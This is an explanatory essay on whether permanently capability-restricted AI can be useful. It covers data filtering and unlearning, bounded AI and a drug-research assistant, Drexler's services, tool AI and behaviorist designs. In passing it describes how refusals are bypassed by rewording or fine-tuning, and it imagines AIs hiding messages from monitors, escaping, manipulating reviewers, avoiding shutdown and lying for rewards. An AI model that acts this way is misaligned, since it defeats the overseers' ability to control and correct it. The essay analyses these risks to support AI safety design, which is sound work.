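# Whether a permanently restricted AI can be useful, and how its limits are designed in

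## What a permanent capability restriction is

A capability restriction is a limit on what an AI system is able to do, rather than on its goals or its users' instructions. Every system has some limits by accident. A chess program, for example, cannot translate Finnish. Some researchers propose deliberate, permanent limits for AI systems that are very capable in most respects, so that they never acquire, for instance, a detailed understanding of human minds or the means to improve their own code. These researchers hope that a few abilities account for most of the danger in a powerful AI, and that a system without them could still design drugs or write software. Critics doubt that the dangerous abilities can be separated from the useful ones, or that anyone would keep the limit in place once it started to cost them money.

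### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts ways of keeping a very capable AI under control into two groups. Motivation selection gives the AI goals that suit human interests. Capability control limits what the AI can do without changing its goals. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes four methods of capability control. Boxing narrows the channels between the AI and the world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires shut the system down when it crosses a set limit, such as showing a new ability in a test. Stunting limits the AI itself by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or training it only on certain data. A permanent capability restriction is a form of stunting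 that limits only selected abilities and is meant to last.

Bostrom objected that stunting an AI too much makes it one more piece of ordinary software, while stunting it too little leaves it clever enough to overcome its handicaps. He was not much more confident about limiting an AI to narrow data. If an AI sees only facts about peptide chemistry, those facts may imply others that nobody meant to include, or bear on other sciences in ways nobody has noticed. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out a good deal by reasoning alone.

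The dilemma is hardest if an AI's makers can adjust only its overall ability. But an AI has many abilities, and its makers might restrict some and leave the rest alone. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, readers disagreed about whether this makes the right amount of stunting easier to find. One thought that having many abilities to adjust left more room for a good setting. Another, citing the effects of stimulants on the human brain, thought that the more parts a mind has, the harder it is to boost some and hold the others constant. Much of the later debate depends on which of them was right.

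Recent work on language models also separates limiting an AI from shaping its goals. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability control should be a goal of its own, separate from alignment (making a model follow human intentions and values), because alignment depends on context. A request that is fine in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere, and people exploit this by disguising harmful requests as teaching material. A capability limit should hold in every context, so that detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for example, is always out of reach. Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control broadly, to include everything from the choice of training data to filters on a finished product's answers. These limits differ greatly in strength, and sorting them requires two distinctions.

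### Built-in or switched, suppressed or removed

A built-in restriction comes from how the makers designed or trained the system, so lifting it means redesigning or retraining the system. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the text they used to train small language models, and the models then did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions.

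A switched restriction blocks a capability that the system still has, and the operator can turn it off. For example, a company may filter out its chatbot's answers about nerve agents, but the underlying model could still produce those answers if the company removed the filter.

A model trained to refuse a request still has the capability. Rathi and Radford point out that users can get round a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt or some further training. Refusals therefore belong with the switched restrictions, even if they have no identifiable switch. They can be confused with permanent restrictions because developers train them into the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training from human feedback, along with data curation, among the safeguards "baked into the model parameters".

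The other distinction is between suppressing a capability and removing it. A suppressed capability is hidden but still present. For example, a model may refuse to explain how a virus spreads, then explain it when a user asks in the past tense or as part of a story. If the capability has been removed, no method can draw it out, as with a model that never learned any virology.

The distinction between built-in and switched restrictions doesn't always match the one between removal and suppression. Machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget a subject, looks built in because it changes the model's parameters, but it may only suppress the knowledge. According to *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can make the model less useful, so many methods aim only for suppression. *LLM Unlearning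 for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model only stops giving the answers under ordinary prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but still there. The highest level is true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with full access to the model's internals and remains an open problem for large language models.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that no evaluation can yet certify that a capability is absent, rather than present but not showing. In practice, then, a capability is called "removed" when people have tried to bring it back and failed, and how reliable that label is depends on how thoroughly they tried.

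### Core algorithms, instrumental convergence and joint systems

The usual explanation for why it is hard to leave one ability out is that all of a system's abilities run on the same core algorithm, meaning its procedures for learning, inference and planning. *Limited AGI*, a short 2017 wiki article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with cars and planes. A general AI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers cannot build one well and the other badly. They would have to know how the system works inside before they could tell which limits match the way its abilities naturally divide.

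In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that learning and competence are separable in principle and in practice. A system might learn quickly and still know nothing about a particular subject. This helps anyone who wants to restrict what the system knows, but the system would keep the ability to learn the missing subject.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency for very different goals to be served by the same means, such as more resources or better thinking. An AI trying to prove a theorem and an AI trying to sell shoes would both do better with more computers. Yudkowsky lists this as an obstacle to limited AI, because the incentive to gain power or ability would arise in many places and designers would have to counter it in all of them. His advice is "don't run the search", meaning that designers should build the system so that it never looks for dangerous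 options, instead of trusting it to look and then pick a harmless one.

A model is part of a joint system that also includes its tools, memory, software, users and surroundings. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observes that a model's abilities may expand when someone places it in software that lets it act as an agent, and shrink when someone monitors its reasoning. Its abilities can expand in some respects while shrinking in others. The joint system's capabilities determine the effects that matter, so a limit on the model only partly determines those effects.

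### Three things "permanent" can mean

The word "permanent" can refer to three claims that people tend to confuse. The weakest is that the model lacks the capability and no prompt or trick can bring it out. A stronger claim is that the larger system the model is part of will still lack the capability as users connect new tools, other software improves and the world changes. The strongest is that the owners will leave the limit in place and rivals won't make it pointless by building the same thing without it.

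Mateusz treats permanence as a question of stability. A system that starts out within safe limits might leave them for internal reasons, because it learns or modifies itself, or for external ones, because its surroundings change or humans alter it. The notes to *Superintelligence 13* raise the worry that a controlled AI only delays the danger until someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. The notes also say this may be too gloomy, since a restricted AI might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

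One experiment shows how much these claims can differ. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train language models with little knowledge of biological threats. They listed terms that signal the topic, such as "pathogen", and in the stricter version of their method removed every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8 to 10 percent of the documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

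The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test of biothreat knowledge in which they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities showed no noticeable damage. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

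The restriction did not hold when the models were given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question along with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts they had never learned, and a search tool could supply the same kind of text. However, picking the right answer from a page that contains it is much easier than planning an attack, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could look things up without the model. Still, a search tool removes much of the protection that the model's ignorance was meant to provide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training-time limits in general, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists removal across several independent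 agents, and through later updates to a system, among the unsolved problems.

O'Brien and colleagues published the models' parameters, so anyone can download them and train them further. Further training combined with a supplied text defeated every defence they tested. They also released the unfiltered model they had used for comparison, which is ordinary good practice in research. A user who wants the missing knowledge can therefore use that model instead of attacking a filtered one.

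### The drug-research assistant

We can try these distinctions on an example from Mateusz, an AI laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. He offers it as a case of "Bounded AI", meaning AI with enough ability to do great good in one domain and justified upper limits on the abilities that would make it catastrophic. The assistant searches the scientific literature and the internet, then uses what it finds to set up computational searches for promising molecules. It designs tests of these molecules in glassware or on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs) and runs the tests, correcting faults as they arise.

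Two kinds of ability are forbidden. The assistant must not be good at modelling human psychology and social life, since that would make it persuasive, and it must not have the computer engineering skills to copy itself or escape to other machines. The other risks are closer to ordinary laboratory accidents, such as a reaction that wrecks equipment, or a drug that scores very well on the search's measure but turns out to be disastrous. Mateusz relies on other precautions for those. A trustworthy person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs, the search favours molecules similar to ones already tested, and any promising drug must still go through full animal and human trials.

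*Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, reports that Bostrom thought strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. He was imagining a patient and prudent system with no opponents, so the estimate does not transfer directly to a laboratory assistant with a supervisor. It still suggests that which abilities a system lacks matters more than how many it lacks, which is a reason to keep the forbidden list short.

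The boundaries of a restriction are hard to draw. Mateusz points out that training for drug research need not involve knowledge of politics or society, but the medical literature includes trials of antidepressants, studies of the placebo effect and research into why patients stop taking their pills. A system that reads it closely will pick up some psychology. Correcting faults may also require programming, since the fault may be in the script that drives a pipetting robot.

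Even if the makers succeed in building a model that cannot persuade anyone, a laboratory might connect it to an ordinary chatbot to write the lab's emails to suppliers, and the combined system would be able to persuade people again. The company might also retrain the model if it finds that customers will pay more for an assistant that can argue with regulators.

### What divides the positions

Views on such systems fall roughly into three camps. Some people, Mateusz among them, think restricted systems can do most of the useful work, because most of it doesn't require the dangerous abilities. Others hold that a limit lasts only if the design never relies on the missing capability. This is the reasoning behind "behaviorist" AI, which does not model minds in detail, and "KANSI" AI, which runs on algorithms its makers understand and does not improve itself. The pessimists hold that keeping a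 restriction permanently means giving up too much, since the system's owner or a rival can always gain by lifting it.

Some of this disagreement is about incentives, but much of it is technical. If all of a general system's abilities share a core algorithm, can engineers leave one out and keep the rest? Does training a limit into a language model remove the capability, or only stop the model from showing it? Even if the model lacks the capability, it still produces protocols, code and research findings that other people use. Could those outputs change the model's surroundings until the limit no longer restricts it?

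## The case that a restricted AI can do most of the useful work

The drug-research assistant comes from the most detailed argument that restricted AI is worth building. Mateusz starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody manages to slow AI down or learns in time how to make an arbitrarily powerful AI safe. He doesn't claim this will happen, but he wants a plan in case it does.

Mateusz takes his account of the danger from Adam Shimi, who describes the alignment problem as dealing with an AI that nobody can interrupt and whose impact on the world has no known limit. He proposes that developers instead build systems whose effects stay within known limits and which people can stop, even if the systems are working against them. Such a bounded AI may act for itself inside its own domain, whereas in Holden Karnofsky's earlier idea of tool AI, humans take every action.

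### Between two thresholds

Mateusz represents each AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for every capability an AI could have, such as skill at chemistry, programming or persuasion. He draws two thresholds through this space. A system above the lower one can deliver a large share of the benefits people hope to get from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and one above the upper threshold could also cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop. He calls the region between them the "Goldilocks Zone" and conjectures that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that stay inside it.

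The upper threshold depends on combinations of capabilities. A system that is brilliant at chemistry but has no social skills might be safe enough, and so might a charming one that knows no chemistry, but a system with both abilities could find a dangerous compound and talk somebody into making it. Mateusz therefore expects systems in the zone to have "spiked" profiles, very strong in a few capabilities and weak in others. Each would be useful in only some domains, so society would need many different systems to get the full range of benefits.

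The conjecture holds only if there is a gap between the thresholds and engineers can build systems that fall within it. If chemistry and persuasion skills always improved together as models grew, a developer might never get a model that was useful for chemistry but bad at persuasion. Mateusz's evidence that capabilities don't always improve together dates from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 models did worse than GPT-4o on some language tasks, and o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Nobody planned these weaknesses, and Mateusz admits they may not last. Whether engineers can produce such weaknesses on purpose is a harder technical question.

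Nobody can place a system exactly in this space either, so Mateusz wants people to be able to interrupt any system that might be near the upper threshold. This works only if people can notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable and can still act at that point. He thinks a system would usually become unsafe before it became too capable to interrupt reliably, which would give its overseers a margin for error.

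### A specification for the laboratory assistant

Mateusz turns the idea into a specification with four entries. Developers state how far the system's effects are bounded and how far people can interrupt them, both inside its domain and outside it. The entries need not be numbers, and they cover the whole joint system, including any filters and human checks. The system counts as a bounded AI if the entries are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage.

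He doesn't fill in the entries for the drug-research assistant, but the safety measures and forbidden abilities that he lists for it suggest something like this:

| | Bounds on the effects | Ability to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside drug research** | The assistant works only in glassware and on organoids, and favours molecules close to ones already tested. It could still wreck equipment or propose a harmful drug. | A trustworthy person or a non-AI program approves each experiment. Animal and human trials come before any wider use of a drug. |
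| **Outside drug research** | The assistant cannot persuade people well and cannot copy itself to other machines. | Staff rely on ordinary computer security, which the assistant lacks the skill to get round. |

The entries for the outside world should be stricter, because a laboratory has much more control over its own equipment than over anything else. Ideally, the system would have no way to affect anything outside its domain. The assistant falls short of this because it searches the internet.

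A stranger proposal, which Mateusz calls "Sumerian Containment", shows what a tighter boundary might involve. Developers would train a scientist AI only on papers translated into Sumerian. Users could reach it only through a weaker AI that translates medical passages into English and refuses everything else. If the scientist AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating people online, and the sudden appearance of Sumerian text would reveal the escape. Mateusz doesn't treat this as a fully serious plan, but it follows the same logic as withholding social skills from the assistant.

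The entries also depend on one another. Computer security contains the assistant only as long as the assistant is bad at hacking, and a human reviewer is useful only if the assistant can't talk the reviewer into agreeing with it. Mateusz says this is why safeguards added after training must be matched with gaps in the model's abilities. Withholding these abilities limits the harm the assistant can do directly and keeps the other safeguards working.

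Some of the jobs in his other examples are much harder to specify. An AI surgeon would rehearse its movements in a digital model of the patient's body, and must not understand that simulation well enough to cheat it. A programming agent must be unable to improve itself, escape or plant flaws in its code. It may be impossible to build a system that is good at software but meets that last restriction, because a programmer who can find security holes generally knows how to make them. The drug-research assistant is one of the easier cases, since chemistry and persuasion at least look like different subjects.

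### Bounded tasks with broad knowledge

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) mainly limits the task an AI system performs, and lets the system know a great deal. His basic unit is an AI service, which delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text and stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, and Drexler has no objection to it having superhuman knowledge of these subjects. If developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, he expects it to spend its computation only on translating. It would have no use for more money or a plan for next year. He thinks instrumental convergence mainly affects systems with goals that are indefinite in scope and extend indefinitely into the future, and a translator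 has no such goal.

Mateusz forbids the laboratory assistant from modelling human psychology well, while Drexler thinks even deep psychological knowledge can be harmless in a system with a sufficiently narrow job. If Drexler is right, developers have fewer abilities to remove, and restricted systems can do more. But the protection then depends on the system keeping to its task. Anyone who obtained the translator and retrained it for a different job would start with all its knowledge of people.

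Customers will want more than translation, but Drexler argues that no single service needs every competence. A collection of services can cover the full range of tasks if some of them develop new services. If a hospital wanted a system to schedule surgeries, an AI-assisted development process would work out what the hospital needs, then build and test the system. The finished scheduler would not contain the tools that made it, so it would not need to rewrite itself. AI technology as a whole could still improve very quickly, because the development tools would help produce better ones.

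Drexler concludes that self-modifying agents with general abilities "offer no compelling value". A collection of simpler systems could provide any service such an agent could, and developers would have more ways to control those systems. They could limit the information each component receives, or restart it from a saved state so that it keeps nothing from earlier jobs. They could also have independent systems check each other's work, which is harder if one agent does everything.

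Drexler's argument is about what people have good reason to build, and he doesn't expect them to build only that. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and any set of services that can develop every kind of AI product can also develop a dangerous agent. He thinks someone will probably build one unless actively prevented, because so many people dream of doing it. He also warns that services could help criminals, and that many services working together might start to act like an agent that nobody designed.

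### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives a simpler rule for what not to build. It traces the main danger to the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Humans are so effective because they have all three. An AI that matched or exceeded top human experts in all three could replace people entirely. Aguirre would prevent anyone from building such an AI, partly through legal caps on computing power, and would allow most other AI.

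Aguirre considers AI systems least troublesome when they have only one of three properties, which are autonomy, breadth and high ability. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do little else. A small language model can talk about almost anything, but not very well and only when asked. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but can't do anything else. A system with two of the properties would be more useful but also riskier. For example, Aguirre thinks the makers of a brilliant general adviser that never acts on its own would need to put major effort into managing it.

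He believes that under this rule "we may lose surprisingly little", partly because people have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guessed that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Narrow systems can also be superhuman at their own tasks, and some need little computation. DeepMind's protein-prediction system AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Human experts can supply whatever the machines lack. In nuclear physics, for example, physicists would do better work with better tools.

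There are also designs in between. Aguirre suggests that a developer might use half of a fixed computing budget to train a general model and the other half on training for a narrower range of tasks. The result would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general ability.

He accepts that cures for many diseases would arrive later. He would still wait, because people can build the riskier systems once they know how to do it safely, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. Most people would get the benefits eventually, but not those who die in the meantime of diseases that faster AI development might have cured.

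The rule is hard to apply because, as Aguirre says in a footnote, pushing hard on one of the three properties usually raises the others. He adds that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what action to take. The incentives to build autonomous AI may also be stronger than Drexler expected. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that large companies had put vast resources into it and were calling that year the "year of the agent".

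Counting a system's properties can also mislead. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive, because of the knowledge it contains. That is close to Mateusz's approach of listing forbidden abilities domain by domain. Driving presents the opposite problem, because a self-driving car needs a good deal of general knowledge about the world to drive safely enough, even though the task sounds narrow.

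Aguirre also sets a higher standard of proof than Mateusz does. When a system acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, stated as the probability of some event, with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The laboratory assistant's specification includes nothing similar, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the probability that an AI persuades its reviewer.

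### AlphaFold as a test case

Mateusz and Aguirre both cite AlphaFold as a narrow system that has done a lot of good. According to the AlphaFold Database, which offers its predictions for free, AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The structure largely determines what the protein does, and researchers often needed a year or more of expensive laboratory work to find one. Because AlphaFold only turns sequences into structures, it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing emails, and its makers never had to forbid them.

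Most of the figures on AlphaFold's influence come from its makers. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that the database has more than 200 million predicted structures and over 3 million users in more than 190 countries. They also cite an outside analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more new experimentally determined structures. Some of that difference may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools early, but it still fits Aguirre's picture of experts who get more done with a better instrument. AlphaFold also helped reveal the shape of the central protein in "bad cholesterol", which researchers had tried to determine for decades and drug designers can now use.

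The system's scope has grown, but it is still not a general system. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs the database with Google DeepMind, announced in March 2026 that the database now included predicted protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime mould protein that looked disordered when modelled alone, but two copies turned out to wrap around each other and form a stable shape. In October 2026 the database also added notes that a specialised language model had extracted from published papers by looking for mentions of particular amino acids and mutations. A narrow system can therefore do some of the reading in biology as well.

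AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a system can be very useful while staying well below Mateusz's upper threshold. His lower threshold is harder to meet because it requires a large share of the benefits of superintelligence, and the benefit many people want most is cures. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, has perhaps the best chance of turning AlphaFold into medicines. In February 2026 the company reported that its new drug-design system more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how molecules bind to proteins. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated this result.

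By late November 2026, Isomorphic had not tested a drug in humans. In *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, published in Hindustan Times, the columnist David Wainer explains why better molecules may not be enough. A drug has to bind to a target in the body, and AI is getting better at designing molecules that do. But most drugs that fail in trials bind to their targets well. They fail because the target was the wrong one, and for many diseases nobody knows the right one. DeepMind could check AlphaFold's predictions against known structures, but a drug company has to treat patients and wait years to learn whether a drug works.

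Wainer also reports a modest forecast from Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Narasimhan thinks that within a decade AI could shorten the average development of a drug from 12 years to about eight. He hopes it could also raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8 percent to 12 percent. That would be a big improvement for patients, though it would not come close to curing every disease.

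An unrestricted AI would also have to wait for the trials, so part of this shortfall has nothing to do with AlphaFold's narrowness. But a more general system might well be better at choosing the right target, which requires weighing scattered evidence from genetics, cell biology and past failures. Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of AlphaFold, now seems to want a broader system to work alongside its narrow one. When it announced $5 billion of new funding in November, it described combining its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over biological systems (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

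People have used general models for other useful work from the start. Mateusz names code generation as one of the few areas where language models were already helping in early 2025, and Aguirre thought a general model with tools might already match experts in programming and mathematics. Wainer mentions a mathematician at Anthropic who claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of Claude, the company's general model. The proof may or may not hold up. These kinds of work have no fixed form of input and output, so it is hard to build a specialized system like AlphaFold for them.

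The laboratory assistant belongs in this group. Mateusz requires it to read widely and to use tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research, itself a general research agent, so it would be a general model with certain abilities missing. AlphaFold never had those abilities because its makers trained it to do one thing. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether anyone can build a general system that lacks selected abilities. It better supports Aguirre's proposal to give human scientists narrow tools and let them do the general part of the work themselves. That would provide some of the assistant's benefits, but more slowly.

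### When a limit is an advantage

Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that a limit can be worth having for its own sake, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as a drawback that safety may justify. A babysitter, for example, would rather look after a child who can't pick locks. Similarly, a company might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI if it can be sure that the human, unlike the AI, can't hack its accounts.

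Part of the advantage is that a limited party can do less damage. Grace also thinks that limits make people easier to read and predict. Most people can't fully control their faces, so others can see roughly what they feel and trust them more. Most people also find it hard to change character completely, so someone who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind. A creature that could play any role perfectly could be kind for just as long and then change completely. People also trust a promise more when the person making it can't easily break it, and they share secrets or give lifts to strangers because of such promises.

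Grace concedes that being less capable can help only in dealings with others, and she knows of no case in which it would help a creature alone in the universe. But most paid work involves other people. Her examples of abilities that could count against an AI are smooth lying, switching between personas and hacking. Two of these overlap with what Mateusz wants to keep out of the laboratory assistant. If customers would pay more for an AI that can't deceive them or break into their systems, a developer has a commercial reason to build one.

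The customer has to know about the limit, though, and nobody can yet certify that a model lacks a capability. A company's word that its AI accountant can't hack is less reassuring than the fact that most human accountants can't. A refusal or a filter would reassure customers even less. The company's interests may also differ from the customer's. In a contract negotiation, a customer may want to deal with a machine that can't lie, while the firm that owns it may prefer one that lies well.

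### The work left out

Mateusz doesn't claim that bounded systems can do everything. He calls a domain "high-risk" if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. His examples include self-driving cars, psychotherapy and medical research, so the laboratory assistant works in a high-risk domain. He thinks such domains can still be suitable for bounded systems if people understand the domains well enough to say which effects to prevent and how.

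Psychotherapy is a hard case for a restricted AI, because a system that can't model human psychology would make a poor therapist. Mateusz could reply that the forbidden abilities change with the domain, so a therapy system might understand people very well and know nothing about chemistry or computers. But it would have the persuasive skill that he wants to withhold from a drug-research system, and it would spend all day talking to vulnerable people.

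Mateusz rules out bounded AI for poorly understood domains where mistakes could do great harm. His main example is automating AI safety and alignment research. Researchers can't write a specification for a system's effects if they don't know what a dangerous effect would look like. A trial will usually expose a bad drug, but a bad alignment method might seem to work until someone relies on it to control a much more powerful AI. He would still let bounded systems take on parts of the research that humans can reliably oversee or check.

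This exclusion weakens the proposal more than it first appears to, because Mateusz assumes that nobody will solve alignment in time and then gives up the use of AI that might do most to change that. The restrictions would therefore have to hold until human researchers, with limited help, found a solution. Drexler was more hopeful. He thought that advanced services could help people understand and solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that this help could greatly improve humanity's position.

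Mateusz also leaves open whether the zone between his thresholds exists, how large it is, and how anyone would measure it. He is unsure whether people could interrupt a system in time. A very capable model might reason in ways that never appear in its written steps, or hide messages in ordinary text. With enough reinforcement learning (training by reward), its written reasoning might stop resembling human language. The laboratory's reviewers could then approve an experiment without knowing its purpose, and only the assistant's lack of certain abilities would protect them.

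## The case for building limits into the design

The simplest way to restrict an AI is to let it work out what to do but prevent it from acting. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a well-known version of this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised a research group that hoped to design a superintelligent AI with goals friendly to humans, and suggested that the group had overlooked a much safer option. Yudkowsky, the group's best-known researcher, replied that this option was less safe than it looked. His own proposals for limited AI try to avoid the feature he objected to.

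### Tool mode

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one by its distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the general scheme in two steps:

1. The program calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, using a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then summarises this calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and some good alternatives. An agent carries out the action.

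The calculation is the same whether a program displays the result or acts on it. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does next, they can always choose the tool version, which only displays the result, and that nearly all existing software allows this. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers and their scores. Such a program doesn't want anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its users. He thought a general AI could work the same way, though he wasn't highly confident that intelligence always divides into these steps.

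Tool mode is a restriction that can be switched off. The program has already found the best action, so its operator only has to change the last instruction to turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky recognised that someone might do this to gain power and recommended security measures to stop them.

*Tools versus agents*, an online post about the proposal, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. In tool mode, a person can read both plans and reject the first. But the AI has still worked out how to kill everyone and shown someone the plan.

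Karnofsky sketched a program that goes through every possible action and predicts the outcome of each. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* points out that no program can do that for a hard problem, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A good planner has to find promising options without looking at most of the others.

An AI that only makes recommendations could still need many of the abilities that would make an agent dangerous, such as programming and scientific research. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that can solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. They had to do original mathematics and invent new software. A planner that improved on the best human solutions would need to do the same kind of work.

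Reporting is also harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible moves, so a useful report has to leave almost everything out. To choose what to tell the user, the AI needs some idea of how the user thinks. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Rewarding the AI for good outcomes instead of accurate reports might only lead it to tell lies that produce those outcomes. Yudkowsky calls an instruction to only make suggestions "just more English" until someone can write it as a program.

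Tool mode is still useful despite this reply, because a person who reads a plan before anyone acts on it will catch some bad ones. Mateusz's laboratory assistant relies on a reviewer for that reason. But the reviewer has to catch every dangerous plan the AI produces, including those too complicated to check. The reviewer also slows things down. Yudkowsky points out that cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a human wouldn't be worth it.

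### Switches in current products

Some of the most capable AI products of September 2026 have limits that can be switched on or off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests from the public but allows them from selected users.

Security teams need to find the same weaknesses as criminals, so removing that ability from the model would hurt defenders too. Selling the model this way also lets the company widen or narrow access without training a new one. However, the company has to judge whom to trust, and a thief who copied the model's parameters would get the cyber skills without the filters.

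### "Don't run the search"

Yudkowsky's advice to designers of limited AI, "don't run the search", comes from a more general rule. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, the wiki where he set out many of his ideas about AI alignment, states that a design should never bring an AI into conflict with its operators.

If the makers of an AI disconnect its computers to keep it off the internet, but the AI is looking for a way to get online, they are relying on its search to fail. They would have to think of every possible route before the AI did. The article mentions an AI that produces phone signals by accessing its own memory in a certain pattern, but the greater danger would be a method that nobody had thought of.

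The makers should build an AI that wouldn't try to go online even if someone plugged in a network cable. They should still leave the cable unplugged, in case they have made a mistake. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells for the same reason, even though their operators don't expect the core to melt.

Arbital uses a shutdown button to illustrate the two ways to follow the rule. One is to make the AI want the button to exist and work, but not want to influence anyone's decision to press it. This is hard to specify. For example, an AI that accepts a shutdown whenever humans want one may try to make sure that they never do.

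The other approach is to build an AI that doesn't think about the button at all. This capability restriction avoids having to specify the right attitude toward the button. But the button is part of the world, and an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it observes may well discover it. An AI that searches for ways to fetch coffee will also, if it is clever enough, look for ways to avoid being shut down before the coffee arrives. Designers want only the first kind of search, and the article calls this a major open problem.

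### The behaviorist design

The behaviorist design applies the rule to knowledge of minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that doesn't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited commands; Yudkowsky calls this a Task AGI. A behaviorist genie could still be extremely good at physics and engineering, which, according to the article, is enough for some achievements that would change humanity's situation.

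The design has five aims, which partly overlap:

- The AI should not simulate people in so much detail that the simulations are themselves conscious and could suffer. Writers on AI call this "mindcrime".
- It should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, because a mind that it imagined in enough detail might begin to influence it.
- It should not manipulate its programmers.
- Its own internal processes should not turn into minds that could suffer.
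- It should find it somewhat harder to improve itself, since it would have to understand its own mind to do so.

Arbital calls this a very severe restriction, because the AI would know little about psychology, its programmers or itself. It couldn't study people to find out what they value, or work out what a user meant by a vague command. If a company asked for a painkiller that patients would tolerate, someone would first have to define "tolerate" as something the AI could measure. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone would give up so much for safety. The AI's makers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling it, although the article suggests that those problems might become significantly easier.

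Arbital describes two ways to build such a system. In one, the makers could give the AI a detector that flags when a problem is about to require a model of a mind. The AI would then switch to one of a few simple, approved models.

This detector would have to be very good. Suppose the laboratory assistant needs to predict when a chemical will arrive, and the delivery is late because of a strike. A good forecast depends on what the strikers and their employer will do next, which means modelling their minds. The detector must detect this and give the assistant a cruder model, such as the average length of past strikes. According to the article, the same applies to anything humans have partly affected, which includes almost everything in a laboratory.

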